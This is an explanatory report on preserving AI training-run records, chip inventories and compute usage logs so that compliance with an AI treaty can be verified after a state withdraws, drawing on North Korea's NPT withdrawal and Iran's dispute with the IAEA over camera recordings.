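# Keeping AI training records and compute logs after a state leaves an AI agreement

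## What would be kept, and why it matters after a state leaves

Treaties that limit weapons or dangerous technologies usually let members leave, and a treaty limiting the development of artificial intelligence (AI) would probably do the same. If a state left, the other members might need to know whether it had complied while it was a member. They would rely largely on documents showing how developers trained their AI models, registers of the specialised chips used for training, and logs of what those chips did. Most of these records would be in the departing state's territory, held by companies subject to its law.

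Suppose a group of states caps training runs, the long computations in which an AI model learns from data, at 10²⁵ FLOP. (A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and the figure is only for illustration.) Some years later, one member gives notice that it is leaving. A rival has intelligence that a data centre in that country broke the cap a year earlier, but the withdrawing state denies it.

An accusation that a state secretly trained a model in breach of the agreement still matters after the state leaves, even though it may then train whatever it likes. The model would give it a head start over members that held back, and the breach may entitle them to a remedy. If leaving ended all inquiry, it would also be the easiest way to hide a violation. The records matter to an innocent state too, since one that leaves for unrelated reasons may have no other way to clear itself.

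As of early December 2026, no international agreement limits training runs. In September the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI risks and a channel for incidents, according to statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). In November the US Treasury secretary said that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. No written statement from the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the US administration's name for AI). TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The White House accord of 29 September is a set of voluntary commitments by six companies, according to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A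 Name?* (2026). CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the signatories have since agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December.

### What a rival could still check

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest survey of ways to check an AI agreement. It describes six: security features inside the chips, devices that tap the network between chips, sensors that measure such things as power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. All six are designed for agreements in force, and most depend on the inspected state's cooperation. A network tap or a power meter measures only current activity, so one installed after an accusation gives no information about the previous year. A state that has left can also unplug existing devices and forbid its engineers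 to give interviews.

After a state leaves, the remaining evidence would come from people who have left the country and are willing to talk, other states' intelligence services, and any records made at the time that someone still has. Baker and colleagues note that a state may be able to run intelligence work on its own, but they call its effectiveness unclear. They say the same of whistleblowers, who may be few or loyal to their employer. A tip from either source can start an inquiry, but to settle it, the verifier (the international body or state that checks compliance) would normally want to compare the tip with records.

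### Three kinds of record

A *training-run record* consists of the data, code, settings and saved model states that document how a developer trained a model. Developers produce this material anyway, because they need to restart a run after a fault and to understand why one version turned out better than another, but they have no reason to keep all of it. Each saved state of a large model takes up terabytes, and a company that has its finished model can delete the intermediate ones. With a complete record, a verifier can estimate how much computing the run used and test the record's accuracy by replay (re-running a piece of the computation to check whether it gives the recorded result). But the developer writes the record, and a developer that secretly breaks the cap will either file no record of the run or file one for a smaller run.

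A *chip inventory* is a register that records each AI chip's identity, location and owner, and any transfer or destruction. No international register exists, but manufacturers, data-centre operators and export authorities each hold part of the information. Manufacturers know what they sold and to whom, and operators know what they installed. The United States, for instance, licenses sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China but not sales of more advanced chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

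In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), Scher and Thiergart advise tracking chips instead of searching for secret data centres. They argue that hidden sites may be hard to find, that the chip supply chain is narrow, and that developers are learning to spread one training run over many sites. They would first count the chips, through self-reports and inspections or by monitoring the factories, and then watch them with cameras or with hardware that reports its own location.

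After a state leaves, the inventory has an advantage over the other records because some of its source material is held abroad. If the state declared 40,000 chips and a foreign manufacturer's books show that it received 50,000, nobody in the state can erase the evidence of the other 10,000. But the inventory does not record what the chips did, and it may not even identify who used them. AsiaOne also reports that the US Commerce Department moved in November 2026 to restrict chips in overseas data centres where Chinese entities can rent computing power. A register of owners would list those chips under the owner's name, whoever rented them.

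A *usage log* addresses that gap by recording what work a set of chips did, and when. Data-centre operators already generate such logs, since the software that assigns jobs to machines has to track them and cloud companies bill by the hour. Scher and Thiergart describe how a verifier could use these logs, a method they call "compute accounting". The operator keeps a registry of its chips' activity, the verifier checks samples of it, and the operator then shows that the unexplained time is too short for a violation.

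A data centre with 10,000 chips has 87.6 million chip-hours in a year. If each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, a forbidden run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 6.9 million chip-hours, which is 29 days on the whole site or 8% of its yearly capacity. The verifier must therefore account for more than 92% of the hours before it can rule out a breach. A log with a missing month is close to useless for clearing a state, even if every other month is perfect. If ten such sites each have just 1% of their hours unexplained, the gaps add up to 8.8 million chip-hours, enough for the forbidden run if the operators can link the sites. Scher and Thiergart warn of this for groups of as few as 5,000 chips, and conclude that a verifier may have to monitor fairly small data centres.

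No single record covers every kind of violation:

| Violation | Training-run record | Chip inventory | Usage log |
|---|---|---|---|
| A declared run used more computing than the developer reported | Reveals it, if complete | Shows only whether the site had enough chips | Reveals it, if the hours exceed the reported total |
| A secret run on declared chips, logged as other work | Does not reveal it | Does not reveal it | Reveals it only if the verifier can test the logged entries |
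| A run on undeclared chips | Does not reveal it | Reveals missing chips, though not the run | Does not reveal it |
| A run split over many small sites | Reveals it only if the developer declared the run | Shows the capacity, if small sites are on the register | Reveals it only if the verifier combines all the logs |
| Release of a model that skipped a required test | Identifies the model, which the verifier can then test | Does not reveal it | May show when the model went into use |

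Undeclared chips are harder to account for. Baker and colleagues treat them as a separate problem from checking declared work, because even perfect records of every known data centre would not solve it. Together, the three records can show that the withdrawing state's declared facilities did not break the cap. To clear the state as a whole, the verifier needs an inventory that it has some reason to think complete.

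### Notice periods and survival clauses

A *notice period* is the time between a state's announcement that it is leaving an agreement and the day its exit takes effect. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice, and the Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court, requires a year. The treaty still binds the state in full during this period, so inspectors keep whatever rights of access they had. This is the verifier's last chance to copy records, question staff and count chips, but the state can also use the time to remove evidence. A verifier that has collected nothing beforehand would have to examine several years of logs in a few months.

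Under the law of treaties, a state can also revoke its notice of withdrawal before the exit takes effect. So a state could give notice, obstruct inspectors during negotiations, and then revoke the notice, losing only the other states' trust.

A *survival clause* is a treaty provision that stays binding on a state after its exit takes effect. Such clauses are common in investment law. For twenty years after a state leaves, the Energy Charter Treaty still protects foreign energy investments made there before its exit. The reasoning is that investors who committed their money in reliance on the treaty should not lose its protection overnight. Members of an AI agreement that held back their own development would be in a similar position, because they relied on a promise and need time to find out whether the other side kept it.

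A survival clause for records would have to contain two obligations. A *retention duty* requires the holder to keep specified records, unaltered, for a set period. A *production duty* requires the holder to hand over or show those records on request. With only a retention duty, a state could comply while refusing to let anyone see the records.

The date a retention duty starts matters as much as how long it lasts. If the duty begins only when a state gives notice that it is leaving, the state can legally delete last year's logs the week before. The duty therefore has to apply to each record from the day it is created.

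### What Article 70 preserves

Where a treaty has no survival clause, the default rules are in Article 70 of the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), in force since January 1980 (English text reprinted in East Germany's law gazette, *Gesetzblatt*, part 2, 1987). Under paragraph 1, the end of a treaty releases the parties "from any obligation further to perform the treaty" but does not affect "any right, obligation or legal situation" that they created by carrying it out before it ended. Paragraph 2 applies the same rule when one state leaves a multilateral treaty, as between that state and each remaining party, from the date its withdrawal takes effect.

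A state therefore remains liable for a past breach after it leaves. If the state in the example exceeded the cap while it was a member, it broke an obligation that bound it at the time, and the duty to make amends arose then. Article 73 of the Convention supports this, because it leaves questions of State responsibility, the law on what a state owes for its wrongful acts, to the general rules outside the Convention.

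A tribunal can rule that a state breached an agreement even when it can no longer order that state to comply, as an arbitration between New Zealand and France shows. In 1986 France agreed to hold two of its agents, who had taken part in the sinking of the Greenpeace ship *Rainbow Warrior*, on a Pacific atoll for three years, but it let both return home early. By the time the tribunal ruled in 1990, the three years had run out, so it declined to order France to send the agents back. It still declared that France had breached the agreement. France's obligation expired rather than ending by withdrawal, but the same distinction applies when a state withdraws.

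Whether a duty to keep evidence survives is much less clear. Suppose the AI agreement requires members to keep logs for ten years and does not mention withdrawal. The remaining parties could argue that the obligation for each log arose when an operator created it, while the state was still a member, and that Article 70 preserves such obligations. The withdrawing state would answer that storing files year after year is further performance of the treaty, from which Article 70 releases it. The withdrawing state seems to have the stronger argument, because the preserved category fits things that are complete when the treaty ends, such as a debt already due, more easily than a task that someone has to go on doing. Still, the text does not settle the point, and a government that wanted to delete its logs would have a respectable legal argument.

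An AI agreement can remove the doubt by stating its own rule, because Article 70 applies only where the treaty does not provide otherwise. An explicit rule would also help because the United States signed the Convention in 1970 but never ratified it, although it accepts much of the content as customary law.

### Four questions about any record

Past cases of withdrawal differ in their subject matter, from plutonium to company accounts, but one can put the same questions to each.

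Whether the record survives depends on who held it and when the duty to keep it began. If the withdrawing state has the only copy, the record's survival depends on that state's goodwill when it is least inclined to cooperate. An *escrow copy*, a full copy held by someone other than the state it describes, removes that dependence. States will resist handing one over, because training data, code and saved model states are among an AI company's most valuable secrets.

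Files are easy to edit, so the verifier needs a way to detect changes. One protection is a *hash*, a short fixed-length fingerprint of a file that changes if anyone alters the file. A state that gives the verifier the hash early cannot later swap or edit the file unnoticed, and the verifier learns nothing about the contents in the meantime. This *hash commitment* proves only that the file has not changed since the state sent the hash. If an operator logs a forbidden run as weather simulation and then sends the hash of that log, the hash will match the false log, and the verifier will need an independent check to expose it.

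A state may hold genuine records but refuse access to them, for reasons ranging from guilt to a reasonable fear of industrial espionage. In *Verification for International AI Governance* (July 2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues outline a way to check records without exposing the underlying data, using special-purpose hardware in the data centres and a separate data centre that both sides have vetted. They think states could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Scher and Thiergart say the shared data centre would be hard to achieve. After an exit, the withdrawing state must also still be willing to send its files there.

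**What follows if the records are missing?** Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could define refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself, and that verifiers could presume it hides a more serious breach, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation. General international law sets a higher bar for such inferences. In the 1949 *Corfu Channel* case, over mines that had struck British warships in Albanian waters, the International Court of Justice accepted that a state without access to another's territory may rely more freely on inference, but only if the inferences leave no room for reasonable doubt. Missing AI logs would rarely meet that standard alone, since companies routinely delete old files to save space. If the agreement required a state to keep the logs, their absence would at least be a breach of that requirement, though after the state leaves, this holds only if the requirement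 was still in force when the logs disappeared.

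## North Korea: reactor evidence destroyed during a withdrawal crisis

North Korea is the only state that has announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), first in 1993 and again in 2003. Under the treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to build any and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which is linked to the United Nations, check their nuclear sites. When North Korea first gave notice, the IAEA was trying to find out how much plutonium the country had made before inspections began. It never succeeded, largely because North Korea withheld some of the evidence and scrambled the rest.

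### The declaration and the samples

North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985 and started a small reactor at Yongbyon, its main nuclear complex, the next year. The treaty gave it eighteen months to bring into force a safeguards agreement, the contract in which a state accepts inspections. The agreement entered into force on 10 April 1992, nearly five years late, according to Fischer's *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA* (1997; DPRK abbreviates North Korea's official name). By then the reactor had run for about six years with no inspector present.

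Part of the uranium fuel in a reactor turns into plutonium, which a chemical plant must separate from the used fuel before anyone can put it in a weapon. In May 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated about 100 grams, far too little for a bomb, from a few damaged fuel rods in a single operation in 1990. The IAEA then took samples of the plutonium, of the residue inside the sealed cabinets where workers had handled it, and of the waste. *North Korean Plutonium Production* (Albright, 1994) describes the results in detail.

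One test dated the plutonium. Plutonium-241 decays into americium-241 at a known speed, and chemical separation removes the americium, which resets the clock. If a sample holds x grams of americium-241 and y grams of plutonium-241, the time since separation is

t = (1/λ) × ln((x + y)/y), where λ = 0.053 per year.

One year after plutonium is separated, americium-241 makes up about 5% of the combined americium-241 and plutonium-241, rising to about 10% after two years and 15% after three. The IAEA's measurements fitted separations in 1989, 1990 and 1991. Cleaning solvents could have distorted the measurements, but the inspectors found the same inconsistencies in places where the operators had never used solvents.

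Other tests found that the plutonium in the waste had a different mix of isotopes, the variants of an element that differ in weight, from the plutonium that North Korea presented, although both supposedly came from the same rods. The IAEA also calculated that the fuel had spent more time in the reactor, or in a more active part of it, than North Korea claimed, which implied more plutonium. North Korea replied that old waste from a 1975 experiment had mixed with the new, but it supplied few operating records to support this.

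The samples showed that the declaration was wrong, but not by how much. North Korea might have processed extra fuel from a small Soviet-supplied research reactor, which would have yielded a few tens of grams of plutonium at most, or it might have unloaded a large part of the Yongbyon reactor and obtained kilograms.

### From special inspection to notice of withdrawal

Waste could have settled the matter, because its quantity and composition depend on how much fuel a plant has processed. The United States gave the IAEA satellite images of two structures at Yongbyon that looked like waste stores. North Korea had covered one with earth and landscaped it, and had banked soil around the lower floor of the other. Inspectors visited the second building in September 1992 and saw a single storey, but had no equipment that could detect a basement. North Korea refused further visits, saying both sites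 were military.

On 9 February 1993 Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general, invoked the agency's power to make a special inspection, which can cover more than the places and information open to routine visits. He asked for access to both sites and for "relevant historical records", according to the *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993). The IAEA's governing board endorsed the request on 25 February and gave North Korea a month to comply. On 12 March North Korea gave notice that it was leaving the NPT.

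Blix replied the same day that the safeguards agreement stayed in force until the withdrawal took effect three months later. He was right about the law, but four days later North Korea declared that it could not receive the inspectors. The IAEA therefore had no access to the evidence it wanted during the notice period, even though it still had full rights under the agreement. In April its board found North Korea in breach and reported it to the UN Security Council, which in May invited North Korea to comply.

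On 11 June 1993, the United States persuaded North Korea to suspend its withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect. North Korea then allowed inspectors to do little more than maintain cameras and seals. Blix told the board in December that such limited work no longer gave any meaningful assurance.

### Why the reactor core was a record

The fuel was still in the reactor. According to Albright, the core held about 7,700 rods, each roughly 50 centimetres long, stacked in 812 vertical channels. North Korea said that almost all of them had been there since 1986 and that it had removed only damaged ones. Albright estimated that its declaration accounted for about 70 rods.

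US intelligence, however, knew of a long shutdown in 1989, which one official put at about 70 days. Albright calculates that this was enough time to replace at least half the core. The removed fuel would have contained 7 to 14 kilograms of plutonium. The separation plant could have recovered 6 to 13 kilograms of it, enough for one or perhaps two bombs. North Korea's declaration might therefore be nearly correct if the core was the original one, but it was wrong by a factor of about a hundred if the core was a replacement.

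The rods could show which it was because each one retained evidence of its *burnup*, the total energy released per tonne of its fuel, in megawatt-days. Burnup rises with every day of operation and leaves a measurable mix of isotopes that nobody can reset.

The average burnup of the whole core would not have been enough to show whether the core dated from 1986 or 1989. At 600 megawatt-days per tonne, Albright's central estimate, the 48 tonnes of fuel would have produced 28,800 megawatt-days, or 1,152 days of output at the reactor's assumed power of 25 megawatts. A core dating from 1986 would have reached this total if the reactor had run at 39% of capacity, and a core dating from 1989 if it had run at 63%. Both figures are believable for a reactor that started poorly and improved later.

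The inspectors therefore needed to know where each rod had been. Fuel at the centre of a core burns several times faster than fuel at the edge, so a lightly burned rod could be an old one from the edge or a newer one from the middle. If the inspectors knew a rod's position, they could compare its burnup with what eight years in that spot should have produced. Rods with too little burnup for their positions would indicate a partial refuelling. The Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Inspectors, Citing Evasion, Leave N. Korea* explained at the time that analysing certain rods would establish their age and so reveal how many North Korea had withdrawn in 1989.

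The IAEA asked for a few hundred rods from specific locations. It wanted to choose them itself, since an operator with something to hide could offer only rods that supported its account. Even then, the result would have depended partly on operating logs. North Korea claimed that the core had burned unevenly in its early years because of how operators had set the control rods, and only the logs could confirm this.

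### The discharge of May 1994

In April 1994 North Korea announced that it had shut the reactor down to change the fuel. On 12 May it told the IAEA that it had begun unloading the fuel without the measures the inspectors had requested. It let them watch the rest of the unloading but refused to let them select rods and set them aside. In talks later that month it offered samples from the storage pond instead. The IAEA declined because nobody could tell which part of the core a rod in the pond had come from, and without that information "future measurements would be meaningless".

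North Korea had told the IAEA that the job would take two months. It worked around the clock, reportedly with a faster unloading machine that Western intelligence had not known about, and by 27 May almost half the fuel was out. Blix warned the Security Council that day that the chance to secure the right rods would disappear within days. The IAEA would then be unable to verify how much plutonium North Korea had produced, or that all the nuclear material subject to inspection was in fact under inspection, as his letter put it in the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. May Lose Track of Korea Plutonium*. On 2 June the IAEA declared that the chance had gone. Operators finished most of the work by the middle of the month. (Accounts often give 8,000 rods, which is roughly what the reactor could hold.)

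North Korea destroyed the evidence by losing the order of the fuel rods, without having to destroy any of them. A developer that handed over every saved state of its models, stripped of dates and machine identifiers, would leave a verifier in much the same position. Refuelling was also an ordinary operation that North Korea had some technical reason to carry out, and its news agency called the demand to stop "utterly nonsensical". The discharge does not prove that North Korea had replaced the core in 1989, because a state with no bomb might also want its rivals to believe that it had one.

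The IAEA board concluded on 10 June that North Korea was widening its breach, and suspended most technical aid. Three days later North Korea left the IAEA. The agency held that this did not affect the safeguards agreement, which depended on membership of the NPT.

Estimates of North Korea's plutonium now ranged widely. For material that North Korea had already separated, they ran from the declared 0.1 kilograms to 13 kilograms. Albright put the plutonium in the newly unloaded fuel at 25 kilograms, give or take 8, still locked in the rods. He also worked out a ceiling for everything the reactor could have made. Its yearly output in kilograms is roughly

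power in megawatts × share of the year at full power × 365 × 0.0009.

At 25 megawatts and an 80% capacity factor, this gives 6.6 kilograms of plutonium a year, or 53 over eight years, though he notes that few people believed the reactor had run that well.

In October 1994 the United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework, under which North Korea froze its plutonium programme in exchange for two modern power reactors and fuel oil. Full checks on its past nuclear activity would wait until much of the reactor project was complete. In Fischer's reading, the United States decided it could accept uncertainty about past plutonium but not further production. The IAEA and North Korea held seventeen rounds of technical talks, at first about preserving information relevant to the checks, but made no progress on the key issues.

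### The written rules on records

North Korea's safeguards agreement follows the IAEA's model for all NPT members without nuclear weapons, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), known as INFCIRC/153. The state must keep accounting records of every change in its stock of nuclear material and the measurements behind it. It must also keep operating records on how each facility ran, how staff calibrated their instruments, and how they investigated losses. Inspectors may examine both. The state regularly sends the IAEA reports based on these records, so the agency has summaries but not the logs themselves.

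Paragraph 53 of the model agreement and Article 53 of North Korea's own, the IAEA's *Agreement of 30 January 1992* (1992), both require the state to keep records "for at least five years". Neither specifies when the five years begin. If they run from the day a record is made, North Korea could have thrown away its first logs under the agreement in 1997. Yet in September 2000 the IAEA estimated that it still needed three to four years of work to verify the initial report.

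The agreement also left a gap for older records. The disputed plutonium dated from 1986 to 1991, before the agreement bound North Korea, so it is hard to see how Article 53 could have required the state to keep logs from those years. The IAEA could demand historical records as part of a special inspection, but North Korea had no clear duty to preserve them. An AI agreement would have the same gap if it covered models that developers had trained before it took effect.

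Article 26 keeps the agreement in force only "as long as" North Korea is party to the NPT. It contains no survival clause for records or inspections.

### What the 2003 withdrawal did to these duties

The Agreed Framework collapsed in late 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of a secret programme to enrich uranium, the other route to a bomb. North Korea began cutting IAEA seals and disabling cameras on 22 December, and ordered the inspectors out five days later. On 10 January 2003 it announced that its withdrawal from the NPT would take effect the next day. It argued that it had already served all but one day of the required notice period in 1993.

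The members of the NPT have never agreed on whether North Korea's withdrawal was valid. If it was, the retention duty and the IAEA's inspection rights ended together on 11 January 2003, though the default rule in Article 70 of the Vienna Convention, whose effect is uncertain, might have preserved them. If it was not, the duties continued, but no inspector was in the country to enforce them. In October 2006, after North Korea's first nuclear test, the Security Council tried to avoid the dispute by demanding in Resolution 1718 that North Korea comply with the safeguards agreement whatever its status under the NPT. North Korea refused. In 2009 the Council affirmed in Resolution 1887 that a state remains responsible for breaches of the NPT committed before it leaves, but it imposed no duty to keep the evidence.

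A 1977 agreement that placed the Soviet-supplied research reactor under inspection, independently of the NPT, may have outlasted North Korea's withdrawal. The 1992 agreement suspended it only while the 1992 agreement was in force, as the IAEA's *The Text of the Agreement of 20 July 1977* (1992) records, so on that wording it should have revived when the 1992 agreement ended. However, the research reactor could account for only grams of plutonium, and the 1977 agreement did not cover the reactor that could account for kilograms.

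The fuel rods from 1994 stayed in North Korea throughout the freeze. When the deal collapsed, North Korea separated their plutonium for possible use in weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *NK Delivers Plutonium Documentation*. This destroyed the rods after the record of their positions in the reactor had already been lost.

### The operating records of 2008

The paper records fared better than the physical evidence. On 8 May 2008, during talks with the United States and four neighbouring countries, North Korea gave American diplomats the operating records of the Yongbyon reactor and its separation plant. Dawn's *N. Korea takes ‘important step’ to N-disclosure* (2008) gives the total as 18,822 pages in 314 volumes. The records dated back to 1986, according to the U.S. State Department's *Update on the Six-Party Talks* (2008), and included daily logs, production notes and receipts.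 Sung Kim, the diplomat who collected them, told reporters that they appeared to be a complete set.

North Korea had kept its logs for up to 22 years, much longer than any rule required, and produced them when it saw an advantage in doing so. The logs were much like the records Blix had requested fifteen years earlier, but it gave them to Washington rather than to the IAEA.

Such logs are useful even if nobody trusts their author. The reactor's daily power has to add up to the burnup of the fuel, the burnup determines how much plutonium the fuel contains, and that amount has to match the product and the waste. A forger would need to keep thousands of pages consistent with one another and with facts outside North Korea's control, such as the 1989 shutdown. But only North Korea had held the logs, and no hash or sealed copy fixed their contents at an early date. In 1993 the IAEA had also sent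 it a list of the principal inconsistencies in its declaration, so anyone who rewrote the logs later would have known which measurements they had to match. Checking the logs for contradictions could therefore show that they were false but could not prove them genuine.

North Korea told the United States in late 2007 that it had produced about 30 kilograms of plutonium. American estimates in 2008 reportedly ranged from 35–40 kilograms at the low end to 50–60 at the high end. Siegfried Hecker, a former head of the US weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, thought inspectors could become highly confident of the real figure, but they would need to analyse the waste and measure how much plutonium had stuck in the plant's equipment. In autumn 2008 North Korea accepted site visits, document checks and interviews but refused to let anyone take samples, and the talks broke down in December. It expelled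 the inspectors again in April 2009.

American analysts also found fresh traces of highly enriched uranium on the pages themselves, according to a Washington Post report that cited unnamed sources and was relayed in Reuters' *New doubts seen on NKorean nuclear plan*. The traces suggested work on uranium enrichment, but US intelligence agencies disagreed about what they meant. According to Arms Control Wonk's *NORK HEU 3 1/2 Years Old?* (2009), the Pentagon's intelligence agency claimed that one particle, from either the documents or a set of aluminium tubes, dated from 2004. In 2010 North Korea showed Hecker an enrichment plant at Yongbyon, but this does not establish where the particles came from.

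Old logs are more useful when a state lets inspectors test them, as South Africa did. It secretly built six nuclear weapons and dismantled them before it joined the NPT in 1991 and declared its enriched uranium to the IAEA. The pilot plant that made the weapons material had closed the year before, but its operating and accounting records survived. When the IAEA's first calculations for the plant did not balance, inspectors checked the daily logs to find out why. They concluded that the amount the plant could have produced was consistent with the declaration. South Africa had destroyed many of its weapon design documents, and no outsider had held a copy of the plant's logs, so its records were no better authenticated than North Korea's. But it let inspectors take samples, question staff and visit undeclared sites. It was also joining the treaty and wanted other states to believe it, an incentive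 that a withdrawing state may not have.

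## Iran: monitoring recordings held by the inspected state

From 2021, the IAEA wanted recordings that its own cameras had made in Iran but that Iran was keeping, whereas in North Korea it had wanted the state's own records. Iran has never left the NPT, but it stopped carrying out a separate agreement that gave inspectors much wider access. The recordings became part of the bargaining over whether to revive that agreement.

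Iran had concluded the agreement, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), in 2015 with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. It limited Iran's uranium enrichment in return for sanctions relief. It also let the IAEA install equipment that the NPT does not require. The IAEA put cameras in the workshops that made parts for centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. A monitor at the Natanz plant measured enrichment continuously, and a flow meter tracked the output of a plant that made heavy water, which some reactors need.

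The United States left the JCPOA in May 2018 and reimposed sanctions. A year later Iran began to drop its commitments one by one. In December 2020, days after the killing of a leading Iranian nuclear scientist, Iran's parliament passed a law requiring the government to suspend all inspections beyond the NPT minimum unless the other parties restored Iran's banking links and oil trade.

### The understanding of February 2021

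On 15 February 2021 Iran told the IAEA that it would stop its extra transparency measures in eight days. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, flew to Tehran. On 21 February he and the Atomic Energy Organization of Iran (AEOI) announced a "temporary bilateral technical understanding" that would last up to three months, as the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021) records. (The IAEA issues a series of reports under this title.)

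The IAEA's equipment would keep recording, but the data would stay in Iran and the agency would not see it. Iran would hand over the recordings if the United States lifted its sanctions. Otherwise, the AEOI announced, the footage "will be deleted forever", according to a chronology by the United States Institute of Peace (USIP). Ordinary NPT inspections would continue.

Iran had therefore accepted a duty to keep the recordings for a short period but no duty to hand them over, and the deal included erasing them at the end. The understanding then lapsed twice in its first seven months, and each time Iranian officials disagreed in public about what would happen to the recordings. The dates and statements below come from USIP's chronology, World Nuclear News' *Iran-IAEA cooperation unclear as 'technical understanding' expires* and USIP's *Iran, Nuclear Watchdog Reach Deal on Monitoring*.

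| Date in 2021 | Status of the understanding | Statements about the recordings |
|---|---|---|
| 21 February | Agreed for up to three months | AEOI: Iran will delete them unless the United States lifts sanctions |
| 22 May | Lapsed | Mohammad Baqer Qalibaf, speaker of parliament (23 May): the IAEA has no right to see them |
| 24 May | Extended to 24 June | Grossi: the erasure agreed in February will not happen. Kazem Gharibabadi, Iran's ambassador in Vienna: the AEOI still has them |
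| 24 June | Lapsed again | Qalibaf (27 June): Iran will never hand them over. Foreign ministry (28 June): no new decision on deleting them |
| 12 September | New arrangement with no end date | Joint statement: new recordings stay in Iran under IAEA and AEOI seals |

Before the June lapse, Grossi wrote to the head of the AEOI to ask whether Iran would keep recording and storing data. A week later he still had no answer. Gharibabadi then wrote that keeping the recordings was a "political decision" to help the talks on the JCPOA, and that the IAEA was not "entitled" to them.

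The two sides also gave different accounts of who held the data. Grossi said in May that the information would remain in the IAEA's custody at each site, while Gharibabadi said that the AEOI was keeping it. Both were partly right, because the data sat in Iranian buildings under IAEA seals. A seal shows inspectors whether anyone has opened a container, but it cannot stop the building's owner from opening the container or destroying its contents.

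The silence over the summer also created a technical risk. Inspectors normally replaced the memory cards every three months, but they had no access to the equipment from 25 May until they serviced it on 20–22 September, almost seventeen weeks later. Grossi said on 12 September that once the JCPOA was back in force the agency would have all the information and "there will not have been a gap", but there was already a gap at one site.

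### Why a gap cannot be repaired

Inspectors cannot measure everything again on every visit, so they measure once and then rely on seals, cameras and regular reports to show that nothing has changed, or to count what has. The IAEA calls this *continuity of knowledge*. Al-Monitor (2026) explains that the agency loses it after going so long without oversight that it can no longer keep track of what it was monitoring.

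For centrifuges the calculation is a running total:

stock now = stock at the last verified count + machines built since − machines scrapped since

The workshop cameras filmed the equipment that made rotor tubes, the spinning cylinders inside every centrifuge, and bellows, the thin flexible joints that connect the tubes in some designs. Every centrifuge needs at least one rotor tube, so a complete recording of tube production gives inspectors an upper limit on the number of new machines.

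Suppose, with invented numbers, that inspectors verify 10,000 centrifuges. Their cameras then run for twelve of the next sixteen months and film 3,000 new rotor tubes. Iran presents 14,000 machines and says it made the last 1,000 during the four months without cameras. Its claim fits the filmed rate of 250 a month. But if the workshops had worked double shifts in those months, they would have made 2,000 tubes, and the other 1,000 centrifuges could be in a hidden plant. Those 1,000 machines would fill six cascades (linked groups of centrifuges) of 166 machines, the size Iran was running at its Fordow plant in 2022.

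If the cameras start again in the seventeenth month, they will record production from then on but not from the previous four months, and the uncertainty about those months will carry over into every later total. Inspectors can count the machines Iran shows them, but the dispute would be about machines it does not show. Iran writes and holds most of the other evidence, such as purchase records for raw materials and the workshops' logs.

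A very short gap in the recordings does less harm, presumably because a workshop can make only a limited number of parts in a few weeks. The IAEA put the limit for such a gap in Iran at three to four weeks.

Usage logs for AI chips would have the same weakness, because a chip that ran an unrecorded job is physically the same as one that sat idle.

### The missing footage from Karaj

In June 2021 a drone reportedly struck a workshop at Karaj, near Tehran, that made centrifuge parts. Iran blamed Israel. It removed the IAEA's cameras soon afterwards and did not let inspectors see them until 4 September, as Davenport (2021), in *Iran Avoids IAEA Censure*, reported for the Arms Control Association. The attack had destroyed one camera, and its data storage unit was not among the debris. (USIP counts six cameras at the site, while Iran International's *IAEA Has Doubts That Iran Surveillance Camera's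 Footage Vanished* counts four.)

Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, presented the removal of the cameras as a response to other countries' broken promises under the JCPOA, according to Karimi and Debre in *Iran’s nuclear chief admits removal of damaged IAEA cameras*. Iran gave other reasons for turning away the inspectors who came to install replacements on 26 September. Gharibabadi said that the workshop was still under a security and judicial investigation and that the deal of 12 September did not cover it. The IAEA said that the deal did cover the workshop.

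The two sides reached an agreement in mid-December, and inspectors installed new cameras that month. The agreement did not cover the missing storage unit. Grossi told reporters that he had doubts about Iran's account and that the unit's disappearance was "very strange". He also said it would be logical to conclude that advanced centrifuges recently installed at Fordow had come from Karaj, although the IAEA had been unable to check whether the workshop was running.

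The Karaj workshop had been without working IAEA cameras for about six months. In June 2022 the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2022) concluded that the agency could no longer recover full knowledge of Iran's rotor and bellows production since February 2021. If Iran returned to the JCPOA, the agency could still check whether Iran's declarations were consistent with the other evidence, including the surviving footage. That is a weaker test, because a false declaration passes if none of that evidence contradicts it. A hash would not have helped at Karaj, because no recording was left to compare with it.

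### The removal of the cameras in June 2022

On 8 June 2022 the IAEA's board passed a resolution criticising Iran for failing to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites. The same day Iran asked the agency to remove all monitoring equipment that went beyond its NPT obligations. Inspectors did so between 9 and 11 June, removing 27 cameras, the enrichment monitor at Natanz and the flow meter at the heavy water plant, according to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (September 2022). About 40 cameras covered by the NPT safeguards agreement stayed in place, as World Nuclear News' *Iran to remove monitoring cameras* noted. The inspectors stored the removed equipment under IAEA seals at the sites where it had been working, and the recordings also stayed in Iran under seal.

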